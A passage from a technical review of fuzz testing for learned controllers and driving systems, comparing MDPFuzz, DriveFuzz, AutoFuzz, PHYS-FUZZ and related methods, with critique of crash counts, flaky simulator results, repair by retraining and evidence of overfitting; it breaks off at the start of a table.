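Poor settings don't seem to explain the result. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried three values of $\tau$ and 20 combinations of $K$ and $\gamma$, and none was consistently better. They noticed that most coverage values were close to either zero or infinity. One would expect this from multiplying many densities, because a density can be larger than 1 and small differences grow quickly. If every fraction in the formula were 1.1, the product over 100 steps would be about 13,800, while with 0.9 it would be about 0.00003. A threshold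 of 0.01 or 0.1 would separate these two sequences equally well. The score may therefore depend as much on how well the models fit typical steps as on whether the controller did anything new.

Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks, so choosing seeds by sensitivity and keeping those with lower rewards seems to work. The exception was the spacecraft task, Lunar Lander, where all three methods did equally well. Each test in this task is defined by just two numbers, the horizontal and vertical force on the spacecraft at the start, so Mazouni and Gotlieb could map the failures by running 4 million evenly spaced tests. The controller failed in about 0.5% of them. The failures were concentrated in some regions, so a good search should have found those regions and stayed there. However, at this failure rate random testing would find only about 25 failures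 in 5,000 tests, so modest differences between the methods would be hard to detect.

### Six methods compared for 12 hours

In July 2026, Kang and colleagues compared MDPFuzz with random testing and four newer fuzzers. CureFuzz uses a small network's prediction error as a sign of novelty and favours tests with high error. G-Model generates tests with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if it resembles previous ones. QDFuzz looks for failures that differ in how the controller behaves. The researchers ran each method for 12 hours in each of three environments and repeated every experiment five times.

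The table shows averages for two of the environments. The number after ± is the standard deviation across the five repetitions.

| Method | BipedalWalker: tests run | BipedalWalker: "unique" crashes | BipedalWalker: input / behaviour clusters | CARLA: "unique" crashes | CARLA: input / behaviour clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 2.0 / 15.8 | 157 ± 7 | 2.0 / 6.2 |
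| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 2.0 / 13.0 | 291 ± 160 | 4.0 / 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 140 ± 58 | 12.0 / 7.4 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 188 ± 18 | 2.0 / 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 8.0 / 2.0 | 77 ± 52 | 10.0 / 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 2.0 / 16.4 | 195 ± 133 | 4.0 / 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on average in every environment. In MountainCar, it found only slightly more than random testing did (5,861 against 5,731).

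### Why thousands of crashes may be a few weaknesses

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the starting state or the path that follows differs. Because the inputs are continuous, this is true of almost any two crashes. If a robot trips over a stump just before some stairs, it will probably also trip over a slightly taller one, and each height counts as another unique crash. A fuzzer that keeps mutating promising seeds can collect thousands of these near-copies.

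To measure diversity, they clustered the crashes twice, once by starting conditions and once by the controller's behaviour. On BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz's 11,945 crashes fell into 2 starting-condition clusters and 13 behaviour clusters. Random testing found about a third fewer crashes but covered 2 starting-condition clusters and nearly 16 behaviour clusters. In CARLA, MDPFuzz found almost twice as many crashes as random testing but covered only 2 behaviour clusters, while random testing covered about 6.

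The clusters are also an imperfect measure. The method of choosing their number only works with two or more, so a score of 2 may just be the minimum. But the clusters seem to capture some real differences. In the examples Kang and colleagues examined, two crashes from one cluster were forward falls at low speed, and two from another were backward falls.

The best method therefore depends on how the tester plans to use the crashes. For someone who wants to fix separate weaknesses, the random tests on BipedalWalker would be more informative than MDPFuzz's larger crash total suggests. QDFuzz covered slightly more behaviours there with less than a third as many tests, which would matter in a slow simulator.

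### What MDPFuzz's win says about coverage

Kang and colleagues probably tested a version of MDPFuzz without coverage, so its high crash count is weak evidence that coverage helps. They write that the replication had shown simpler methods to be better, and that they "therefore" used the updated version. They don't state whether this version calculates coverage, but they attribute its success to needing little computation, and the poor results of SeqDivFuzz partly to its coverage calculations.

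The number of tests also suggests that the 2026 benchmark ran MDPFuzz without coverage. On BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz ran 81% as many tests as random testing in the same 12 hours. In the replication, coverage more than doubled the running time in this environment, so with coverage on, MDPFuzz would probably have run less than half as many tests as random testing. If the benchmark did leave coverage out, it supports the same conclusion as the replication.

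The CARLA result is uncertain. MDPFuzz found an average of 291 crashes over five repetitions, with a standard deviation of 160, so the standard error of that average is about 72. Its lead of 134 crashes over random testing is less than two standard errors. Kang and colleagues call MDPFuzz's overall advantage statistically significant, but they give one result for all three environments together. Their test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, can't give a two-sided $p$-value below 0.0625 with five pairs of results, so it could not have established a significant difference in CARLA alone.

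### Screening out impossible tests

A crash count can also include tests that no controller could pass. Pang and colleagues checked that each start was legal. CARLA rejects abnormal starting positions, for example, and they limited the speed of the aircraft in ACAS Xu. In BipedalWalker they also placed flat ground between obstacles so that the robot could always get past them. But a legal start in traffic may still lead to an unavoidable collision.

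Kang and colleagues used a second controller to screen out impossible tests, but this screen also discards fair tests that both controllers fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first controller fails 10 impossible tests and 90 fair ones, and that the second controller passes 60 of the fair ones. The screen keeps those 60 and removes the 10 impossible tests, but it also removes the other 30 fair ones.

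Those 30 may be particularly useful for studying overfitting. Two controllers trained in the same simulator may have learned the same shortcut, such as relying on other cars to always brake at junctions. Both would fail a test with a car that doesn't brake, and the screen would discard that test as if it were impossible. Using a second controller trained in more varied traffic would make this less likely.

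In CARLA, the screen can also let through failures that were partly bad luck. Mazouni and Gotlieb point out that other cars choose their direction at junctions at random, and they know of no way to control this completely. The second controller may have succeeded because a car turned left instead of right. Running both controllers several times from each start would show whether the difference is consistent.

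In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) used a known solution instead. They searched each level of the game Super Mario Bros. for one successful sequence of moves, backing up whenever Mario lost a life. They used the points where the search had to back up as tests, because these points are close to danger but the successful sequence continues safely from them. This avoids shared weaknesses but requires a search that can find a solution.

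### Comparing a state with an easier one

Another method, π-fuzz (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022, *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*), uses the controller's own success as evidence that a test is fair. It compares pairs of states in which one is easier than the other, meaning that every solution for the harder state $s$ also works for the easier state $s'$. If the controller succeeds from $s$ but fails from $s'$, it could have avoided the failure by taking the same actions as it did from $s$.

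For example, suppose a controller steers a car safely past three obstacles. The tester removes one and leaves everything else the same. Any safe path past three obstacles is also safe past two, so if the car now crashes, the test can't have been too hard. The simplified Atari games rely on similar reasoning but a looser definition of "easier", since a person may find a game easier after a change even though the old moves no longer work.

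*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* reports that this approach found avoidable failures in three single-player games. The researchers had to design the easier states by hand, mainly by making obstacles easier to avoid. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) shows how to generate pairs of harder and easier states automatically for planning problems, where the rules are written in a formal language. According to the same paper, deciding without such pairs whether a controller could have done better from a given state is as hard as solving the planning problem.

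π-fuzz misses any failure that occurs from both states, such as a car that crashes with three obstacles and with two. It is therefore conservative, like the second controller, but it doesn't need another controller and can't lose tests to a weakness that two controllers share.

*Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to rewards. The extended test runs the controller $N$ times from each of the two states and reports a bug if the easier state gives a lower reward in all $N$ comparisons. If the two states were equivalent and ties never occurred, this would happen by chance with probability $1/2^N$. With $N = 5$, that is about 3%, so 1,000 equivalent pairs would produce about 31 false reports. With $N = 10$, they would produce about one.

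### What retraining repaired

If a controller fails because its training left something out, adding the crashes to its training data should help. Pang and colleagues tried this on ACAS Xu. They labelled the frames of crash sequences with the actions that would have avoided a collision, then retrained the networks on these and an equal amount of ordinary data. A new 12-hour search found 29 crashes, down from 139. Average reward on 3,000 random starts barely changed, from 30.73 to 30.74.

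Because MDPFuzz searched for new crashes rather than repeating the old tests, memorisation of the old cases can't explain this drop. The drop suggests the networks already received enough information to avoid most collisions. But the paper reports only one search before and one after, and in the replication the number of crashes on ACAS Xu varied widely between repetitions.

Extra training by itself can also change a controller, so Tappler and colleagues compared repair with a longer version of the original training. To repair controllers that failed some Super Mario tests, they retrained them on successful runs through the same parts of the level. On Level 3, the first repair reduced test failures to nearly zero, but the controllers still earned low rewards because they failed at a point that no test covered. A second repair with data from that point improved the reward and kept test failures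 low. Extending the original training did not make the controllers safer.

On Level 4, the first repair fixed most of the original failures but caused new ones elsewhere, so the controllers became less safe overall. A tester who reran only the original failing tests would have missed the new failures.

Eniser, Lin and colleagues added testing to training from the start. At regular intervals they looked for bugs in a fixed pool of state pairs, then started some of the next training runs from the states they had found. This clearly reduced the number of bugs in two of six tasks, slightly reduced it in two others, and had mixed results in the last two. High-reward controllers became somewhat less common.

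They warn that training can overfit to the bugs when there are only a few, so in one task they used the states that triggered them less often. Their evaluation can't rule out overfitting, because they counted bugs in the same pool that supplied the training states. Testing on a second pool, unused in training, would show whether the controllers had improved more generally.

### Old failures replaced by new ones

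Kang and colleagues repaired the BipedalWalker controller six times, each time using crashes found by a different method. After each repair, they repeated the 12-hour search with the same method. They also ran each repaired controller on 1,000 random terrains, on which the original had failed 16 times.

The table shows the results. The last three columns follow from the failure rates in the paper, assuming that its "regression" rate is the share of all 1,000 terrains on which only the repaired controller failed.

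| Source of the crashes | Crashes found by the same method, before and after | Old failures fixed (of 16) | New failures | Total failures after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 4,399 → 4,044 | 10 | 20 | 26 |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 → 7,203 | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| CureFuzz | 804 → 804 | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| G-Model | 773 → 664 | 14 | 11 | 13 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 → 75 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| QDFuzz | 2,418 → 1,414 | 12 | 15 | 19 |

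Every repair fixed most of the old failures, but new ones largely replaced them. After repair with the crashes QDFuzz had found, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes, the largest drop in the table, but total failures on random terrain rose from 16 to 19. No change in total failures is clearly distinguishable from chance. Even for random testing, with 10 failures fixed and 20 new ones, chance would produce a difference this large about 10% of the time.

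The retraining may not have taught the controller much about the crashes. Any small change to the network could alter which terrains make the robot fall. Retraining another copy for just as long on ordinary data alone would show how many failures change without any crash data.

Kang and colleagues also tested each repaired controller with the other five methods. Random testing found 47.8% more crashes after the controller was repaired with CureFuzz's crashes, which they interpret as overfitting to CureFuzz. But overfitting should have made the controller better against CureFuzz itself, and CureFuzz found as many crashes as before. CureFuzz's count may be a poor measure of robustness, though. In the main benchmark, it found exactly 1,000 crashes in all five repetitions, the same as its number of starting seeds, so its method of discarding seeds may limit the total.

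QDFuzz is a better example of overfitting to a fuzzer. After repair with QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found fewer crashes, but MDPFuzz found 30.7% more and random testing found 15.1% more. Only repair with SeqDivFuzz's crashes improved results against all six methods. The paper's text gives these improvements as 17.5% to 79.5%, but its table includes one of 2.0%.

All these percentages are hard to interpret because the crash counts before repair are much lower than in the main benchmark, although the environment, time limit and stated settings are the same. For example, random testing found 4,399 crashes before repair but 8,026 in the main benchmark, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. After the repair with CureFuzz's crashes, random testing found 6,502, which is more than the first count but less than the second, so it is unclear whether the repair did any damage.

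### Overfitting or ordinary mistakes

Most of the crashes in these studies are weak evidence of overfitting, because the test conditions may be similar to the training conditions. The BipedalWalker controller failed on 1.6% of random terrains before any fuzzing. If it was trained on similar terrain, those failures show that it is imperfect, but not that it fails when familiar conditions change. MDPFuzz finds such failures faster but doesn't show why they happen.

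Pang and colleagues found that states from crash runs activated the networks' neurons in different patterns from states in normal runs. This might mean that the controllers had reached situations missing from their training, but a falling robot has unusual joint angles whatever the cause, and its network will respond differently to them. The same ambiguity affects the warning system that Kang and colleagues built. It usually distinguished crashes from normal runs with more than 95% accuracy, but it had learned from the last 25 steps before each crash, when the robot may already have been falling.

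π-fuzz comes closest to separating the causes because it rules out difficulty. A controller that passes three obstacles and then hits one of the remaining two must have relied on something that changed when the third disappeared. It may have learned to use that obstacle as a landmark, which would be overfitting. Its steering may also be so unstable that any change to the picture can cause a crash. Adding a harmless object far from the road would help to tell these apart, since a controller with unstable steering should crash then as well.

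A more general check would copy the CoinRun experiment. Testers would record the initial states used in training and compare the controller's failure rate on them with its failure rate on new initial states from the same generator. A controller that failed mainly on the new states would have overfitted to the training ones, rather than having ordinary weaknesses that cause failures equally often on both. Neither Pang and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues made this comparison, although it needs only random testing and a record of the initial states used in training.

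## Driving and mobile-robot fuzzing in simulators

MDPFuzz changes only a run's initial state and usually tests one learned controller. Scenario fuzzing applies the same loop to a whole vehicle system, including its sensors, planning software and steering control. The fuzzer varies the weather, the positions, speeds and timing of other road users, and sometimes the sensor data. An oracle then checks whether the vehicle crashed or broke a traffic rule. Much of such a system is hand-written code, so a crash may come from a programming mistake rather than anything a network learned.

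### How DriveFuzz builds a scenario

*DriveFuzz* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested two driving systems in the CARLA simulator. It divides a driving system into four layers. Sensing collects data from cameras, laser scanners and GPS, and perception interprets it. Planning chooses a path, and actuation turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. *DriveFuzz* tests all four layers together because a fault in one may become visible only in another.

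A DriveFuzz scenario consists of a map, a mission (a start and a destination), other road users, slippery patches called puddles, and eight weather settings such as rain, fog and the height of the sun. A vehicle or pedestrian may obey all traffic rules, carry out a set sequence of moves such as lane changes, head straight for its destination regardless of traffic, or stand still.

1. Choose a seed, which is a map and a mission. The experiments used 40 seeds.
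2. Add a road user or a puddle.
3. Make several altered versions, for example with a different starting position, speed, road friction or amount of fog, and run the driving system in each.
4. If a run violates an oracle, save it and move on to the next seed.
5. Otherwise, keep the version with the worst driving and return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, give up on the seed.

A run fails if the car hits something, speeds, leaves its lane, runs a red light or stands still for more than 60 seconds without a legitimate reason. To test these rules, Kim and colleagues caused each kind of failure on purpose in 100 scenarios, for example by switching off traffic-light detection. The rules missed only four failures, all because of a known fault in CARLA's lane sensor.

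### Scoring runs that end safely

Step 5 requires a way to rank runs in which nothing went wrong. Kim and colleagues decided against code coverage because it soon stops rising in a driving system, however much testing remains to be done. They used a driving score instead:

$$\text{score} = -\left(N_{acc} + N_{brake} + N_{turn} + N_{over} + N_{under} + \frac{c}{d_{min}}\right)$$

The first three terms count the simulation frames with hard acceleration, hard braking and hard turning. The next two count frames in which the car turned more than it steered (oversteer) or less (understeer), usually because its tyres were slipping. Braking counts as hard at 0.6 times the acceleration of gravity, enough to stop from 60 miles per hour in under five seconds. $d_{min}$ is the smallest distance to another road user, and $c$ sets how much that distance matters.

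The choice of $c$ can decide which run the fuzzer keeps. In a made-up example, one car brakes hard for 12 frames but gets no closer than 4 metres to anyone, while another brakes hard for 3 frames and passes a pedestrian at half a metre. With $c = 1$, the scores are −12.25 and −5, so the fuzzer keeps the first run, although the second was closer to a collision. With $c = 10$, the scores are −14.5 and −23, so it keeps the second.

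A car can also score well by driving smoothly in the wrong place. The extended version of *DriveFuzz* (2022) gives the example of a car smoothly following a fake lane painted on the road that leads onto a pavement.

An earlier fuzzer, AV-Fuzzer, guided its search only by the distance to other vehicles, so it had no guidance towards failures such as skidding on an empty road. It also varied only two other cars and counted only collisions between vehicles. Kim and colleagues concluded from AV-Fuzzer's source code that it would miss 26 of the 34 bugs that DriveFuzz found.

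### What DriveFuzz found

One of the two tested systems was Autoware, a full driving system that car manufacturers use and that has qualified for driverless operation on public roads in Japan. Any learned parts would be in its perception layer, where driving systems often use trained networks to recognise objects. Autoware localises by matching laser scans to a map and steers towards a point further along the planned path, and neither method involves learning. The other system, Behavior Agent, comes with CARLA and drives by hand-written rules.

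Of the 34 bugs, 33 were new. The developers had confirmed ten of the 34 by publication. The table sorts the new bugs by the cause Kim and colleagues identified.

| Where the bug was | Logic error | Missing feature | Bad setting or data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 14 | 2 | 1 | 17 |
| Behavior Agent | 8 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| CARLA itself | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Some of the logic errors are serious. To save computation, Behavior Agent checked for obstacles only in its own lane, so it drove into other cars when it changed lanes or entered a roundabout. Autoware's laser scanner misidentified flat road at the bottom of a steep hill as a large obstacle, and the car stopped there permanently.

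### A robot among obstacles and a convoy with false GPS

PHYS-FUZZ searches for collisions of mobile robots. In *Fuzzing Mobile Robot Environments for Fast and Automated Crash Detection*, Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan tested it on a simulated Husky, a four-wheeled robot about a metre long. The Husky ran the standard navigation software of ROS, a widely used robotics framework. This software plans paths on a map and has no learned controller.

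In each test the robot had to leave one U-shaped obstacle and enter another. The second obstacle had eight possible positions and eight orientations, and each obstacle had three possible widths and three depths, for a total of

$$8 \times 8 \times 3^4 = 5{,}184 \text{ layouts}$$

Woodlief and colleagues ran every layout five times. The robot reached its goal in 82.9% of the 25,920 runs, gave up in 11.8% and collided in 5.2%.

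They then used the stored results to compare search methods. PHYS-FUZZ predicts the danger of an untried layout from the most similar layouts it has already run. It measures danger by the time to impact, meaning how soon the robot would hit something if it kept moving as it was. For each run it finds the one-second stretch with the lowest average, $v$, and converts it to

$$h(v) = 10\left(1 - e^{-v/5}\right)$$

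A crash scores 0. The curve makes differences between near misses count more than differences between safe runs. Going from 0 to 1 second changes $h$ by 1.8, while going from 9 to 10 seconds changes it by 0.3.

In seven days of computing time, PHYS-FUZZ found 56.5% more failures than random selection. Most of this gain was possible without the physical measurements. BASE-FUZZ, a simpler version, learned only from passes and failures and treated each position or angle as an unrelated label. PHYS-FUZZ found only 7.0% more failures than BASE-FUZZ, so BASE-FUZZ must have found about 46% more than random selection ($1.565/1.07 \approx 1.46$). All the methods drew on the same stored runs, so the comparison is fair, but it covers one robot and one kind of obstacle.

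Fuzzers can also corrupt sensor data. Hickey and Vlahopoulos (2026), in *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, simulated a military-style convoy in which one vehicle follows another. They intercepted the follower's GPS signal and blocked it, shifted it by a constant amount or made it drift. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the most successful tests, chose each fault's start time, duration and size. It compared every run with a fault-free run, so it could distinguish a normal trip from one the vehicle barely completed.

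An offset of 1.1 metres combined with a drift of 0.1 metres per second was enough to cause a failure. The error starts small, but if the drift lasted a minute, the reported position would be about 7 metres wrong, roughly the width of two traffic lanes. A follower with no other way to find its position would then lack information that any controller needs, so the failure is weak evidence of overfitting.

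### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A fuzzer that controls the traffic can always cause a crash by driving another vehicle into the tested car. Kim and colleagues therefore made all road users start at least a few metres apart and limited their speeds, for example to 20 miles per hour for cars and 6 for pedestrians. No road user can appear mid-run, and a pedestrian can't wait at the kerb, then step out at the last moment.

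These rules still allow another car to drive into the tested car from behind. Four of the 30 bugs in the two driving systems concern collisions from the side or rear. Kim and colleagues classify them as missing features because the car detected the approaching vehicle but did not steer or accelerate to avoid it. That is fair if the car had room to escape, but a car waiting at a busy junction may have none. Running a second controller from the same start, as Kang and colleagues did in CARLA, would help distinguish avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. Woodlief and colleagues avoided the problem in their robot tests by using only layouts that the Husky could complete.

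### Counting one crash many times

Like MDPFuzz, driving fuzzers can report many near-copies of one crash. Zhong, Kaiser and Ray (2021) try to limit these in *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles*. Their fuzzer, AutoFuzz, counts two violations as different only if their starting conditions differ by more than a user-set threshold.

AutoFuzz trains a small network on earlier runs to predict which new scenarios will produce a violation. It runs the likeliest scenarios first and adjusts less likely ones to raise their predicted chance of a violation. If an adjustment would create an impossible scenario, AutoFuzz uses the nearest possible one instead. On average, it found 10% to 39% more unique violations per scenario type than the best competing method.

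A threshold on starting conditions reduces near-copies, but violations that pass it can still share a cause. Behavior Agent couldn't plan a new route after missing a point on its path, which caused collisions in some scenarios and lane departures in others. AutoFuzz's rule would probably count these as separate violations. Kim and colleagues counted 34 bugs by replaying the recorded failures and tracing each one through the layers by hand. This takes far more work, but the total is much closer to the number of faults that need fixing.

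### When the same test gives different results

Counting crashes also assumes that a test that fails once would fail again. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2026), in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked this by running 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each. The driver was TransFuser++, a learned controller that turns camera images, laser scans and the car's speed directly into driving commands. Ninety-six of the scenarios (43.6%) were flaky, meaning their results changed between runs.

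Osikowicz and colleagues counted a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any rule changed between runs, even from one collision to two. The share of scenarios that sometimes passed and sometimes failed may therefore be considerably lower than this figure. But collisions with other vehicles were among the results that varied most, and many fuzzers look mainly for these collisions.

Ten runs of one motorway scenario, in which a neighbouring car was supposed to cut in front of the tested car, produced six different sets of violations. In one run, the neighbouring car pulled ahead before changing lanes and caused a severe collision. In another, it was still behind when it changed lanes, and the tested car recovered from a lighter impact and finished the route.

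To see how quickly two runs diverged, Osikowicz and colleagues compared every observation and action, giving each pair a similarity between 0 and 1, and multiplied the results together. In CARLA the product fell below 10% within 12 seconds of driving. This sounds worse than it is, because 12 seconds at 20 steps per second involve 480 comparisons, and an average similarity of about 99.5% would be enough:

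$$0.995^{480} \approx 0.09$$

The runs usually began to differ as soon as the scenario loaded, and in 217 of the 220 scenarios they had diverged by the third observation. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave varying results. But the MetaDrive tests used a different driver and easier traffic, so the simulator may not explain the whole difference.

The driving system can also cause the variation. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran eight test generators, including DriveFuzz, on Apollo, Baidu's driving system. The generators produced 6,158 scenarios, of which 658 ended in a collision. When Huai and colleagues repeated those 658 scenarios nine times, each round reproduced 86% to 91% of the collisions, but only 471 (71.6%) occurred every time.

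Apollo's modules run at the same time and exchange messages. Its planning module always gives the same output for the same input, but small differences in timing change which messages it has received when it plans. Huai and colleagues recorded the messages, worked out which ones the planner had probably used, and reran the planner alone on those messages. This reproduced 97% of the original plans exactly. In all 658 cases, these included a plan that would lead to the collision.

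The 187 collisions that didn't always recur may still reveal real faults. Message timing also varies in a real car, so a bad plan that appears in one run out of five is still a fault. In one such scenario, Apollo turned left from a straight-only lane and hit a waiting car in 4 of 20 runs.

As with language-model agents, a tester can mistake this variation for the effect of a perturbation. A scenario that causes a crash in 20% of runs would still produce ten safe runs in a row about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$), so ten safe runs don't prove that a scenario is harmless.

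*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) studies flaky results in systems other than cars: a lift control system and a small mobile robot. The lift simulator is deterministic, but the system that assigns the lifts uses a genetic algorithm, which makes random choices.

One remedy is to run each test in more than one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes the idea that failures should be more reliable when two simulators agree on them. However, requiring agreement may exclude a real fault that appears only in the simulator that models it properly. For example, if only one simulator models tyre grip accurately, the other may never show a skid.

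### How semantic image fuzzing keeps scenes realistic

A perception system can also fail a test because the altered image could never occur in reality. In *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022) start from real road photographs in which people have labelled every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Labelling each image took more than 90 minutes on average. The fuzzer changes the photograph and its labels together, so the new image is already correctly labelled.

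To add a car, the fuzzer uses the labels to check that the photograph contains a road. It then searches the other photographs for a real car with a suitable angle, perspective, lighting and surroundings, copies it into the scene where it doesn't overlap another car, and labels the added pixels as "car". It can also add pedestrians, or change a car's colour without changing the labels.

Let $r$ be the original image and $y$ its labels, and let $\delta_r$ and $\delta_y$ be the matching changes to each. A perception system $P$ passes if its answer for the new image is close enough to the new labels:

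$$\left| P(\delta_r(r)) - \delta_y(y) \right| < \epsilon$$

DeepTest transforms the whole image, for example by adding rain or fog, without changing its meaning. Semantic changes can add a pedestrian to the scene, which is closer to what a driving system has to handle.

Woodlief and colleagues generated 150,000 images this way for five perception systems and found significant errors. They describe the images as "subjectively realistic", which is a weaker claim than a measured rate of false alarms. The method also limits the range of tests to keep the images realistic. For example, it can't add a wrecked car, because the labels in the photographs don't distinguish wrecked cars from intact ones. Because it tests perception on single images, it doesn't show whether a car would have crashed.

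### Would the failures occur on a real vehicle?

Some failures exist only in the simulator. In one DriveFuzz test, Autoware drifted off its path in a left turn and steered further and further left to correct itself, but CARLA didn't apply the commands properly and the car hit a building. In another, CARLA's map listed a lane blocked by gas tanks, and the car got stuck behind them. Faults in CARLA account for 3 of the 34 bugs, or about 9%, but they could have caused a larger or smaller share of the crashes.

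For the other bugs, the evidence is mostly indirect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a possible gap between simulation and reality, and the extended version of *DriveFuzz* lists reproducing the failures on a real vehicle as future work. Hickey and Vlahopoulos report that their drift failures resemble behaviour seen in earlier testing with GPS errors, but that doesn't show how often a simulated failure would recur outside simulation.

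Faults in hand-written planning code probably transfer from simulators to real roads better than errors of learned perception do. A planner that checks only its own lane for obstacles will do the same on a real road if perception gives it the same information. A failure to recognise a simulated pedestrian is less certain to recur, because the network may have reacted to something in the computer-generated image.

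Road tests can't replace simulation. Woodlief and colleagues cite an estimate that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate their reliability. They also cite the robotaxi company Waymo, whose safety validation methods use simulation to test on a larger scale but still require driving on real roads.

### Why a crash is seldom evidence of overfitting

Only a learned component can overfit, and few of the bugs DriveFuzz found seem to come from learning. Kim and colleagues attributed 22 of the 30 bugs in the driving systems to logic errors, six to missing features, two to bad settings, and none to training data. Even when Autoware failed to obey traffic lights, it had detected them, but the software then failed to find the right label for them.

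A hand-written system can nevertheless look overfitted. Autoware measured distances from the centre of the car and mistakenly ignored the car's width when it planned a turn. In one scenario, this error made the car hit an obstacle between 14.60 and 15.26 metres from its starting position, but not one nearer or further away. Moving the obstacle by less than a metre could turn a pass into a crash. A tester who saw only the results might suspect a network that had memorised certain positions.

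For each of the 11 bugs that involve a nearby object, Kim and colleagues also varied the object's colour, shape, position and path, as well as the weather, to see which mattered. The bugs depended on the object's position, path or, in one case, height, but never on its colour or the weather. This fits a planning fault better than overfitting to appearance.

Crashes of learned controllers are harder to interpret. AutoFuzz tested one learned controller, two rule-based controllers and one industrial-grade controller. When Zhong and colleagues trained the learned controller further on the violations AutoFuzz had found, its violations fell by 75% to 100%, so most of its failures were avoidable. But the improvement doesn't show whether the controller had relied on incidental features of its original training or had seen too few dangerous situations.

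As with MDPFuzz's crashes, it would help to compare familiar and new conditions, here by running the same traffic event on training roads and on new roads of similar difficulty. Suppose a controller crashed in 1 of 10 runs on a familiar road and 8 of 10 on a new one. Flaky results alone would produce such a gap only about 0.5% of the time, if the runs are independent. Testing a reference controller trained on more varied roads could then show whether the new road was simply harder.

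## Rare failures that random testing misses

Random testing works well for a controller that fails once in 50 runs, but one that fails once in 100,000 can pass every test its developers are able to run. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues looked for such rare failures in two simulated tasks in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). In the first, a learned controller drives a car around a track with no other traffic, and a run fails if the car hits a wall. In the second, a controller keeps a humanoid body standing, and a run fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres.

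A test sets only the starting condition, either the shape of the track or the body's posture. Uesato and colleagues took the postures from successful runs of another controller to ensure that recovery was possible from each one. They trained five controllers for each task and measured each one's true failure rate with 5 million random runs.

### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

One way to find failures faster is to train a second network to predict them, but it needs many examples of failures to learn from. The typical humanoid controller fell once in 110,000 runs, and its training had taken fewer than 300,000 runs. Earlier versions of the same controller fell much more often, so the method uses the record of their falls from training.

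1. During training, record each run's starting condition, whether it failed, how far the training had progressed, and how much random noise the training software added to the controller's actions.
2. Discard the earliest runs, in which the controller failed very often. Uesato and colleagues kept the last 150,000 driving runs and the last 200,000 humanoid runs.
3. Train a small network to predict the probability of failure from the other recorded information.
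4. Draw many random starting conditions (1,000 tracks or 10,000 postures) and predict the risk of each.
5. Run the finished controller from the riskiest one.
6. If it succeeds, return to step 4 with new random starting conditions.

Step 4 is cheap because it doesn't use the simulator. The table gives the results for the median of the five controllers.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 1 in 1,000 runs | 1 in 110,000 runs |
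| Runs to find a failure with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in runs compared with random testing | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time to find a failure with random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with the predictor, including its training | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

The reductions are medians of five separate ratios, so they differ slightly from what the other rows suggest. Drawing ten times as many candidates in step 4 lowered the number of runs further, to 3 for driving and 11 for the humanoid. The humanoid controllers did not become steadily more reliable during training, so Uesato and colleagues tested the version of each one that they estimated to be most reliable, which was not always the final version.

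A simpler method is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures in training. For the median humanoid controller, this took about 10,000 runs to find a fall. But one of the five controllers didn't fall from any of those postures, although it still fell from others. It may have learned to handle those specific postures without becoming reliable in general, which would be a form of overfitting. If each posture was rerun only once, it may also have stayed up by chance. The study's other failures are weak evidence of overfitting, because the humanoid's test postures came from the same collection as its training postures.

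### When early and late failures differ

The method assumes that early and late versions of a controller fail in related situations. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is a product:

$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the difficulty of starting condition $x$, and $h(\theta)$ is the weakness of version $\theta$. As an invented example, let $g$ be 0.5 for a track with a hairpin bend and 0.01 for a gentle track, and let $h$ be 0.4 for an early version and 0.002 for the final one. The early version crashes on 20% of hairpin tracks and 0.4% of gentle ones, while the final version crashes on 0.1% and 0.002%. The final version crashes 200 times less often, but it still crashes 50 times as often on hairpin tracks as on gentle ones. A predictor that learned from the early version's crashes would therefore correctly choose hairpin tracks for testing the final version.

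Later training might instead fix the hairpin crashes and cause new ones on gentle tracks, for example by teaching the controller to drive too fast there. The predictor would keep choosing hairpins, which the car could now handle, so the search could do worse than random testing. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the final controller's failures look nothing like those of earlier versions.

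Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, collected data that help to check this assumption. They reran most of the starting conditions recorded during the training of three learned controllers, using the final version of each. One parks a car, one keeps a humanoid upright, and the third, DonkeyCar, drives from camera images.

| Controller | Failures recorded in training | Of these, passed when rerun | Recorded passes that failed when rerun |
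|---|---|---|---|
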